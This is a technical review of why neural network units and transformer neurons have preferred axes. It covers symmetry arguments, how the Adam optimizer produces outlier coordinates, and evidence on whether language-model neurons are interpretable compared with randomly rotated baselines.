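If ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for every x and A is invertible, then A can only reorder the units and multiply each one by a positive number. To prove this, let ej be the vector with 1 in coordinate j and 0 elsewhere. For x = −ej the right-hand side is zero, so A has no negative entries. For x = ej the equation then gives Aej = Bej, so B = A. For x = ei − ej, with i and j different, it gives ReLU(Aei − Aej) = Aei. If the ith entry of a row of A is positive, the jth entry of that row must therefore be zero, so each row has at most one nonzero entry. Since A is invertible, each row has exactly one, and these entries lie in different columns.

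Godfrey and colleagues also checked this on a small network that classifies photographs. They transformed the values entering one layer's ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

Other nonlinearities allow slightly different changes. Of those in the table, leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a slope below 1 instead of setting them to zero, and GELU and SiLU are smooth functions similar to ReLU.

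| Nonlinearity | Linear changes that the next layer can undo |
| --- | --- |
| None | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU and leaky ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling |
| tanh | Reordering and sign flips |
| GELU, SiLU and the logistic function | Reordering |
| Gated layers | Reordering and any nonzero rescaling |

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restates the lemma for current models and derives the permitted scales from power series. If the nonlinearity σ(t) = a₁t + a₂t² + … satisfies σ(ct) = cσ(t) for some nonzero c, then cᵏaₖ = caₖ for every k. GELU and SiLU have a t² term, so c² = c and c must be 1. tanh has only odd powers, so c³ = c and c can be 1 or −1.

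Language models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma use gated layers, in which each hidden unit computes two linear functions of the input, the gate and the value, then passes the gate through a nonlinearity and multiplies the result by the value. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that the output weights can cancel any rescaling of the value, because the value stays linear. For example, multiplying a unit's value weights by −3 and dividing its output weights by −3 leaves the network's function unchanged. A strongly negative activity in such a unit can therefore be interpreted only together with the unit's output weights.

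Biases add a few symmetries that the lemma does not cover. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the example of a sine unit, which has the same output with weights −w and bias π − b as with w and b, because sin(π − z) = sin z. This symmetry flips the sign of a unit's weights but does not mix the unit with others.

### Special axes without features on them

The lemma covers changes that work for every vector a layer could receive. It makes the axes special, but a network can still use them in ways that leave its units undetermined. Suppose a network without biases has to reproduce two coordinates, x1 and x2, with four ReLU units. Let u1 and u2 be the same coordinates after a rotation by any angle. Two of the units compute ReLU(u1) and ReLU(−u1), and the other two do the same for u2. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, the decoder can recover u1 and u2 by subtraction and rotate them back into x1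 and x2. The error is zero at every angle, and equal weight decay gives every angle the same penalty. Large biases like those in Refinetti and Goldt's autoencoders have a similar effect, because they keep the units on the linear part of ReLU, which does not interfere with rotation.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, explain when a unit lacks this freedom. ReLU(z) equals |z|/2 + z/2, a bent part plus a straight part. In the four-unit network, the bent parts cancel, and the straight parts can rotate as they do in a linear network. If the function computed by the whole network still has a bend, then every network reachable by the symmetries in their catalogue keeps at least one unit whose threshold lies on that bend. So each bend in the function fixes a unit's direction, though several copies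 of that unit may together produce the bend.

Training can also determine which of several functions a network learns. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two ReLU units on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks started from random weights and reached six solutions, which fell into two families. The similarities between the codes for different inputs in one family were almost uncorrelated with those in the other.

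Larger networks agree only partly on their units. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one trained image classifier to the later layers of another trained from a different random seed. When the map between them could only reorder and rescale the units, accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most layers. An unrestricted linear map did clearly better, so the networks had not simply learned the same units in a different order.

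### The parts of a transformer

Language models are usually transformers, which have a separate residual stream for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which passes a set of hidden units through a nonlinearity. The lemma implies that the MLP's hidden units have a privileged basis.

Attention allows more changes of coordinates. Each attention head computes a query vector q for one token and a key vector k for another, and scores the pair by the dot product qᵀk. For any invertible matrix G, replacing q with Gq and k with (G⁻¹)ᵀk leaves every score the same. The softmax function that follows acts only on the scores, so it doesn't restrict G. Many models also rotate fixed pairs of the coordinates of q and k by an angle that depends on the token's position, which does restrict G. The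 vectors that a head copies from one token to another, called values, pass only through linear maps, so their coordinates are arbitrary too.

The layers read from the residual stream and write to it through matrices. Without normalization, we could transform the stream by any invertible matrix and adjust these matrices to compensate. But transformers normalize the stream before each part reads it. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by its root mean square, which depends only on the vector's length. Rotation preserves length, so we can still rotate the stream but can't stretch or shear it, much as with equal weight decay in a linear autoencoder.

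The exception comes from the gains, learned factors that multiply each coordinate after normalization. With gains of 2 and 1, the vector (1, −1) becomes (2, −1), and rotating it by 45 degrees gives (2.12, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which the gains change to (2.83, 0). Gains therefore distinguish the axes unless they are all equal. But the normalized vector goes straight into linear maps, so we can multiply the gains into those matrices and set every gain to 1 without changing the model's function. RMSNorm without gains treats all directions alike, and Li and colleagues note that compression methods such as SliceGPT and QuaRot use this property to rotate the residual streams of trained models. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), but this direction is not the axis of any unit.

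### Large coordinates in the residual stream

On this analysis, a feature in the residual stream should point in an arbitrary direction and spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each. But Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates held values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for what had broken the symmetry. In a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-coordinate stream, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value, their threshold for an outlier.

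To avoid depending on a threshold, Elhage and colleagues measured kurtosis. They computed it across the coordinates of the stream's vector for a single token and averaged the result over tokens, whereas the section on independent components used the kurtosis of one unit's activity over many inputs. If features point in random directions, the coordinates look like independent draws from a Gaussian and the kurtosis is close to 3. One coordinate 20 times the typical size of the other 1,279 would raise it to about 74. The kurtosis in the trained model was far above 3, but after a fixed random rotation of the same vectors it was almost exactly 3.

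High kurtosis shows that the axes are preferred, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule this out, because features aligned with the axes could have Gaussian activities.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes:

- **Normalization.** They replaced LayerNorm with a version that has a single gain for all coordinates and does not subtract the average. The tails were, if anything, heavier.
- **Numerical precision.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might favour keeping large and small values in separate coordinates. Rotating all the matrices of the trained model changed its loss far less than using a different random seed did.
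- **One rotation during training.** They trained a model that applied the same fixed rotation whenever a layer read from the stream, and reversed it whenever a layer wrote to it. The kurtosis in the stream fell to 3, but in the coordinates in which the layers did their computation it stayed as high as before.
- **Separate rotations during training.** When every read and write had its own rotation, only small tails remained, mainly in early layers.

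Both rotated models reached the same loss as the ordinary one, so good performance does not require the special axes. The outliers seem to require many layers that operate on the same coordinates. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the Adam optimizer, the strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes, causes them, but did not test this directly.

### How Adam depends on the axes

If we rotate the weights, plain gradient descent follows a rotated path, as it did in the linear autoencoder. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second plus a small constant ε. On the first step, this moves every weight by almost exactly the learning rate η, regardless of the gradient's size.

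If two weights have the gradient (3, 1), gradient descent with learning rate η moves them by −(3η, η), and Adam moves them by −(η, η). In coordinates turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (1.41, 2.83). Adam again moves the weights by −(η, η), but in the original coordinates this step is −(1.41η, 0). Adam's two steps therefore point 45 degrees apart, although the loss and the starting weights are the same, while gradient descent takes the same step in both coordinate systems.

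In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout with the other optimizer. The two models reached the same loss, though Adam needed only about one-sixteenth as many steps. The result comes from one small model, but other experiments that change only Adam's relation to the axes also suggest that Adam gives a network preferred axes.

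*From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces OrthoAdam, an optimizer that rotates each gradient before computing Adam's averages, so that the scaling no longer acts along the axes in which the model stores its weights. The outliers almost disappeared. A related optimizer, SOAP, rotates the gradients into the principal directions of recent gradients and scales them there, as *ARO* (2026) describes. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), SOAP reduced the outliers in transformers with 130 million parameters.

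A larger ε also reduced them. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (2026) gives a likely reason. When ε is much larger than the gradients, Adam divides every coordinate by nearly the same number, so its step becomes −η/ε times the average gradient. This step does not depend on which orthonormal basis is used.

These experiments show that separate scaling produces the large coordinates, but not exactly how. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) suggests that Adam's updates tend to lie along the axes, which concentrates variance in single coordinates, whereas SOAP spreads it out. This account does not predict which feature ends up on which coordinate.

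### Which optimizers respect rotation

*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) examines what happens when we rotate the weights during training. Gradient descent needs no adjustment. Momentum, a running average of gradients, can be rotated along with the weights. Adam's average of squared gradients cannot, because it holds only the squares of the individual gradient components, g1² and g2². Computing the squares in rotated coordinates also requires the product g1g2, which Adam does not store.

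Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives a general criterion. Let G be the gradient of a weight matrix, and suppose that rotating the code changes G to GQ. An update that depends only on the current gradient respects every such rotation exactly when it has the form

H(GGᵀ)G,

where H is any matrix computed from GGᵀ. Rotation leaves GGᵀ unchanged because GQQᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ, so the whole update changes only by the final factor Q. Gradient descent satisfies the criterion, with H equal to a multiple of the identity. A fixed nonlinear function of each entry of G never does.

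Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, produces an update that rotates with the momentum matrix. It takes the singular value decomposition of the momentum matrix, G = UΣVᵀ, and sets every nonzero singular value to 1, which gives the update UVᵀ. Multiplying G on the right by a rotation Q turns Vᵀ into VᵀQ and the update into UVᵀQ. Practical versions approximate UVᵀ with a polynomial in GGᵀ multiplied by G, which rotates in the same way. Lau and Su (2026) point out in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* that Muon respects rotations on both sides of a matrix, so it favours neither input axes nor output axes.

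Singh sorts the common optimizers as follows.

| Respect rotation | Depend on the axes |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Adam |
| Adam with one shared scale for all weights | RMSProp |
| Muon | signSGD and Lion |
| Shampoo | Adafactor |

The choice of optimizer affects what the network learns as well as how its units represent it. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but had differently rotated queries and keys. With gradient descent, both members of a pair kept computing the same function, apart from rounding errors. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights, which determine the attention scores, differed by 56%.

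Another experiment tested how well nine optimizers recovered a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it uniquely. With each optimizer at its best learning rate, all those in the left column recovered the matrix more accurately than any in the right. Making Adam's scales gradually more uniform lowered its error from 0.57 to 0.20. But respecting rotation does not guarantee a better answer, since Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of five matrix sizes when Singh held one of Shampoo's settings constant.

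Adam's dependence on the axes can also be useful. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, find that the principal directions of the loss's curvature lie closer to the weight axes in trained networks than random directions would. Scaling each weight's update separately, as Adam does, works best when these directions are close to the axes.

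### Networks without preferred axes

Bird also removes the preference that comes from the nonlinearity. An isotropic activation function changes the length of the whole code vector but not its direction:

f(z) = σ(‖z‖) z/‖z‖.

An activation function can apply tanh to a vector's length and keep its direction. This function maps (1, −1), which has length 1.41, to (0.63, −0.63), which has length 0.89. Rotating the vector 45 degrees counterclockwise before or after applying the function gives (0.89, 0). The function is nonlinear, but it commutes with every rotation, so it does not make individual units distinct from mixtures of units.

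This lets us simplify a trained network, because the neighbouring layers can absorb the two orthogonal matrices in a weight matrix's singular value decomposition. The remaining diagonal matrix connects each unit to just one unit in the next layer, with the connections ordered by strength. In an image classifier with 100 hidden units in each of two layers, this simplification changed the outputs by less than 0.001%. Removing the 25 weakest connections changed them by about 1%, and removing the 75 weakest by about 63%. Bird did not try to match the accuracy of the best ordinary networks. Training such a network with Adam would still favour the axes in which the weights are stored, so a control with no preferred axes also needs an optimizer that doesn't favour any.

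Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, compared linear, isotropic and ReLU-type networks. They used Adam to train each network, which had 16 residual layers of 256 units, to classify handwritten digits. For each layer, they found the input direction to which the weight matrix responds most strongly. They then measured the cosine similarity between the directions of adjacent layers, ignoring sign. Unrelated directions would have a similarity of about 0.05.

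| Activation function | Commutes with rotation | Similarity of adjacent layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Yes | 0.26 |
| Isotropic | Yes | 0.44 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.9 | No | 0.27 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.5 | No | 0.53 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.1 | No | 0.91 |
| ReLU | No | 0.96 |

All leaky ReLUs have the same symmetries, so the lemma cannot explain the differences between them. They differ in how much the result changes when a rotation is applied before the activation instead of after it. For the vector (1, −1) and a 45° rotation, the squared difference between the two results, divided by the squared length of the activation's output for that vector, is 1 for ReLU but only about 0.006 for a leaky ReLU with slope 0.9. A nearly linear activation therefore still gives the network preferred axes, but it only weakly favors them.

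In the linear network, no nonlinearity fixes the axes. Its gradients were similar from layer to layer, but its weights were not. The loss is constant along the directions that rotate one layer relative to the next, so the gradient has no component along them. But Adam scales each weight's update separately, and this put between 38% and 86% of the length of each update into directions that leave the function unchanged. When Jeong and colleagues removed this component, the similarity of the weights stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 over a period in which it otherwise fell to 0.16. They ran this test with only one random seed.

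The isotropic network is a less clean control because its low score came mostly from gradients that were less alike. Its weights followed its accumulated gradients closely, so its layers had not drifted apart in the same way. The measure also shows only whether layers share a set of axes, not whether single units represent anything in particular.

In a small transformer, removing the nonlinearity from the MLP's gate lowered the similarity of adjacent gate matrices from 0.66 to 0.37. Adding a nonlinearity to the attention values, which normally have none, raised the similarity of the value matrices' output directions from 0.04 to 0.47. Neither change affected the model's prediction quality much.

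### Testing a given layer

These results suggest a procedure for finding out whether a layer has preferred axes and where they come from.

1. **Inspect the symmetries.** List everything that acts on the layer's coordinates, including nonlinearities, gains and penalties, and find the matrices that the neighbouring layers can undo. If only reordering and rescaling remain, the architecture makes the axes special. The other steps then test whether training has used them.
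2. **Measure the kurtosis.** Compute it across the coordinates for each input, which reveals a few large coordinates, and also for each coordinate over many inputs, which reveals sparse activity along an axis. For MLP units, use the values before the nonlinearity. ReLU turns pure Gaussian noise into values with a kurtosis of about 5.4, so the values after it look special even in an untrained network.
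3. **Compare with random rotations.** Apply many random rotations to the same vectors and repeat both measurements. For a random direction in d dimensions, the expected kurtosis across coordinates is 3d/(d + 2), which is close to 3 for a large model but only 2.7 for 20 units. If the original axes fall within the range of the rotated ones, this test gives no evidence that they are special.
4. **Retrain with an optimizer that respects rotation.** Start from new random weights, because such an optimizer has no tendency to move features off axes that Adam has already chosen. Compare the models at equal loss, not after equal numbers of steps. Check every matrix connected to the layer, since runs with Muon may still use a version of Adam for the embedding matrix, which writes directly to the residual stream. If the kurtosis falls to the level of the random rotations, the optimizer was responsible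 for the excess. If it stays high, the cause lies in the architecture, the objective or the starting weights.

Retraining a large model may take too much compute. Singh's paired networks can test the optimizer with less. The test uses two copies of a network, one with its starting weights rotated in a way that leaves the function unchanged. Both copies train on the same data for a few steps, and then their outputs are compared. Training a third copy with a tiny random change to its starting weights shows how much of the difference is due to rounding.

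## Whether the preferred axes of language models are interpretable

An MLP's hidden units have a privileged basis, so single units (called neurons in this literature) can represent single features. But they may not. A neuron could matter a lot to the computation and still respond to a mixture that nobody can describe.

De Varda and colleagues' point about arbitrary coordinates suggests that convincing descriptions of neurons are evidence for the axes only if the neurons are easier to interpret than random directions in the same space.

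### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is an observation, whereas superposition is a hypothesis that could explain it.

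In 2022 Nelson Elhage and a group at Anthropic demonstrated superposition in small autoencoders with more features than hidden units. The encoder was linear, and the decoder was its transpose followed by a bias and ReLU. The network kept only the most important features when features were often active, much as PCA does, but stored extra features along overlapping directions when each feature was rarely active.

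Two hidden units can hold five features in this way, as arrows 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with the value 1, the decoder computes 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU sets the other four values to zero and leaves 0.69 for the active feature. Slightly longer arrows would restore this to 1. Two features interfere when they are active together, but they seldom are if both are rare.

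The reconstruction depends on the encoder only through W1ᵀW1, so the five arrows can rotate together without changing it. Elhage's group therefore also put a ReLU on the hidden units. Some units then represented single features, but as the features became rarer, more units became polysemantic. So even with a privileged basis and a known list of features, a network need not give each feature its own unit.

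Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought superposition was common, which would make neurons the wrong place to look for features. Early interpretability scores for neurons supported this view. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in a 2023 study of a one-layer language model. In another project that year, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

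### The control with rotated axes

The control is easy to run on an MLP because its last step is linear. Let h be the vector of activations after the nonlinearity, and D the matrix that maps h to the residual stream. For any orthogonal Q, replacing h by Qh and D by DQᵀ leaves the output Dh unchanged. One can then analyse the coordinates of Qh as one does the neurons, by switching them off or describing the passages that activate them most. The difference between the neurons' scores and those of the rotated coordinates shows how much the axes contribute.

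Experiments on image classifiers have had conflicting results. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images that most activated single neurons and random combinations of neurons, and the combinations seemed as interpretable as the single neurons. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues used a stricter criterion, measuring how much a unit's activity overlapped with human labels for parts of an image. When they randomly rotated one layer of a classifier, most of the matches between units and labels disappeared.

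*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in the classifier AlexNet with the principal directions of their activations. The most important principal directions gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and participants in a user study found them more interpretable. Being more interpretable than random directions is therefore only a minimum requirement for neurons.

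The control must also select directions the same way the researcher selects neurons. If a researcher picks the best of 10,000 neurons for a task, the fair comparison is the best of 10,000 random directions. Even if the neurons do clearly better, the architecture alone may be the cause, so the experiment also needs a control network with random weights.

### How few neurons a prediction needs

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons Llama 3.1 8B uses to match a verb to its subject, as when it prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns. They then tested the ranking on 40 new pairs by leaving the top-ranked neurons alone, replacing every other neuron's activity with its average, and measuring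 how much of the preference remained.

About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, and replacing them instead removed nearly all of it. Circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the matrix D, had to be about 100 times larger than circuits of neurons. With a better method of estimating effects, neurons also matched the features of sparse autoencoders. Results on two Gemma 2 models were similar.

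The comparison with MLP outputs comes close to the control, because each output coordinate mixes all the neurons in the layer. But the output has 4,096 coordinates and the hidden layer has 14,336, so the two spaces differ in size as well as in their axes. Arora and colleagues attribute the gap to the privileged basis, which could be tested directly by rotating the hidden layer.

Their ranking uses each neuron's estimated effect, which is the change in its activity between the two sentences times the sensitivity of the verb preference to that neuron. Suppose only one of two neurons changes, by 2, and the preference has a sensitivity of 1 to that neuron and 0 to the other. The effects are 2 and 0. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the changes become 1.41 and 1.41 and the sensitivities 0.71 and 0.71, so each coordinate has an effect of 1, and it takes both to account for the same total. After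 a random rotation of all 14,336 neurons, it would take about 1,800 coordinates to account for half of that one neuron's effect. Accounting for the verb preference would therefore probably take far fewer neurons than rotated coordinates, but the margin needs measuring.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured sparsity on ordinary text. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%) and set the others to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

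Part of the rotated baseline for this test follows from geometry. A random rotation makes any vector's coordinates look like draws from a Gaussian, and the strongest 7.8% of them account for about 38% of the vector's squared length. If the strongest neurons account for much more than that, the difference is due to the axes. Finding how much the loss would rise with rotated axes requires an experiment.

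Later in November 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models had to keep a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Gemma 3, this share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number kept still rose because larger models have many more neurons.

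| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A rising number means that a full account of one prediction gets longer as models grow, but it doesn't show that any single neuron is harder to interpret. The shares also need to be compared with the rotated baseline. The strongest 37.9% of randomly rotated coordinates would hold about 86% of the squared length, so a share that large is weak evidence that the smallest Gemma model's axes are special.

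The sparsest result also depends on which neurons one counts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. If one ranks all active neurons together, 12% are enough to stay within the limit.

### Learned features that match neurons

A transcoder is a sparse network trained to reproduce an MLP's outputs from its inputs. Its training doesn't use the MLP's hidden activations, so it gets no direct information about the neurons' axes. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of their features were copies of single neurons.

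They counted a feature as a copy of a neuron if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with that neuron's directions. In Gemma 3 4B, a random direction's best match among all the neurons would have a similarity of only about 0.08. This calculation assumes evenly spread directions, but the gap is too large for chance to plausibly explain the matches.

About two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, copies of neurons made up 5.9% of the transcoder features in the smallest model and 37.1% in the largest, and accounted for 57.9% and 82.8% of all feature activity. Part of the increase is because the larger models had more neurons, while the transcoders all had the same number of features. The early layers had few copies.

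The copies of neurons were also the most reproducible features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random weights, as Paulo and Belrose had done with sparse autoencoders. Of the features that reappeared in the second transcoder, 78% were copies of neurons when the transcoders had 32,000 features, and 48% when they had a million.

Many of the remaining features depended heavily on their random starting directions. In transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active, features that did not match a neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions, while those that matched one had turned almost perpendicular to theirs. In another type of transcoder, most active features moved away from their starting directions whether or not they matched a neuron.

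Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the computations by measuring how each network's output responds to small changes in its input. The transcoder's responses had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The copies alone did as well as the whole transcoder, while the other features alone reached only 0.05.

These results are strong evidence that the neurons' axes are real features of the computation, but weaker evidence that people can interpret those axes. Each neuron's nonlinearity shapes the function that the transcoder must imitate, so a good imitation should tend to recover the neurons even if they mean nothing. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's toy experiments, a small network that learned from another also formed imperfect copies of the other network's units. Training a transcoder on an MLP with random weights would show how much of the matching requires meaningful neurons.

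### What single neurons do

Each neuron in Qwen3-32B has two poles, one for each sign of its activity. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and warns that the numbers depend on how far one looks into weak activity and on what counts as one job.

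On this account, a neuron's meanings are related because each new meaning extended an earlier one. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A random direction should combine things with no such history, so auditing random directions the same way would test both the explanation and the percentage. The low scores from 2023 cannot replace this control because the models, tools and standards have all changed.

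In a more informative comparison, Cammarata changed the architecture of the image model InceptionV1 while keeping its size and training data the same, which made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy. Neurons therefore do not all look interpretable under this method of inspection, although the comparison is between networks and not between axes.

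Tigges and colleagues defined a neuron's job by which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output. They traced these circuits and grouped them into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that dominated the others. Automated agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge could use a description to tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. When a neuron was removed, activity simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

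The 95% figure compares passages that activate the neuron with random text. A random direction also has passages that activate it most, and a capable agent may find something they share. Tigges and colleagues ran random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes, but the paper's summary doesn't report the margin over them.

The strength of the activity matters too. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten passages for each of two neurons and asked it which neuron a further passage belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the passages were only the most strongly activating ones, but did noticeably worse when the passages came from the whole range of activity.

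*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

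This result is consistent with the earlier finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because it concerns what neurons add, not what they respond to. A random direction might also rarely add two recognizable concepts, because it adds none, so the useful comparison is how often neurons and random directions each add exactly one.

The practical tests are somewhat easier to interpret. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that adding selected neurons' output vectors steers a model about as well as trained methods do. Random directions probably wouldn't work as well, so this is evidence that the selected neurons are interpretable, though not that neurons in general are.

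The table shows what each main result measures neurons against.

| Result | Comparison | Margin over random or rotated axes stated with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arora and colleagues: about 200 neurons suffice | Sparse autoencoders and coordinates of other layers | No |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski: learned features copy neurons | Other random seeds and starting weights | No, but chance alignment is easy to calculate |
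| Cammarata: about 90% of poles have one main job | Scores from 2023 | No |
| Tigges and colleagues: descriptions are 95% accurate | Random text | No, although the study includes random-direction baselines |
| Shone and Dunlap: two unrelated concepts in 1% of cases or fewer | None stated with the figure | No |
| inneratom-ai: the share of neurons needed falls with size | Models of different sizes | No |

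The choice of text is another source of doubt. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explanations are most useful for unfamiliar behaviour, and proposes testing them on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. The post reports no experiment, but in 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the apparent meaning of a neuron could change with the data set.

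A rotated baseline would address part of this objection. If a collection of texts makes directions easy to interpret, random directions should benefit too, so the preferred axes' margin over them would measure the interpretability that the texts don't explain. This comparison would not test whether the descriptions hold for other texts.

Sorting the tokens can have a similar effect. inneratom-ai found that neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective on the tokens that the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied may differ, because its routing depends less on the token's identity.

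### What superposition may still explain

Some concepts do not have a neuron of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "public health". A classifier that used selected neurons detected the pairs with an average score of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the text that activated the selected neuron most strongly almost never contained the pair. For transcoder features, the text with the strongest activation contained the pair in 75.6% of cases. A high detection score can therefore come from a neuron that responds mainly to something else, and the best of thousands of random directions might also score well.

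In another case, Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". Three polysemantic neurons in one layer were active, and none was specific to red, but transcoder features that combined two to four neurons were. *NeuronScope* (2026) also finds several meanings in single neurons. It divides a neuron's activity into parts and describes each part separately. In three language models, these descriptions predicted the activity better than a single description per neuron did.

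Superposition could explain such cases, but they don't establish it. A network may combine a few neurons to represent a colour, just as it combines letters to represent a word, even if it hasn't run out of neurons. Supporting superposition would require showing that unrelated features share neurons because the network has fewer neurons than features.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that this kind of compression occurs in the residual stream but not among the MLP's neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the 32 MLPs have 458,752 neurons, which all write to a stream with 4,096 coordinates. Many of their output directions must therefore overlap, whatever the neurons represent.

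This proposal fits the symmetries of the architecture, which single out particular axes for the MLP's neurons but hardly any for the residual stream. Features could therefore line up with individual neurons and still overlap in the residual stream.

Such overlap would limit what interpretable neurons can explain. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from the older view that neurons are polysemantic, but the main problem they raise applies even if every unit has one meaning. Units in different layers are connected through the narrow residual stream, so two unrelated units can have a strong connection that does nothing useful. Someone who knew what every neuron meant would still have to find out which connections matter.
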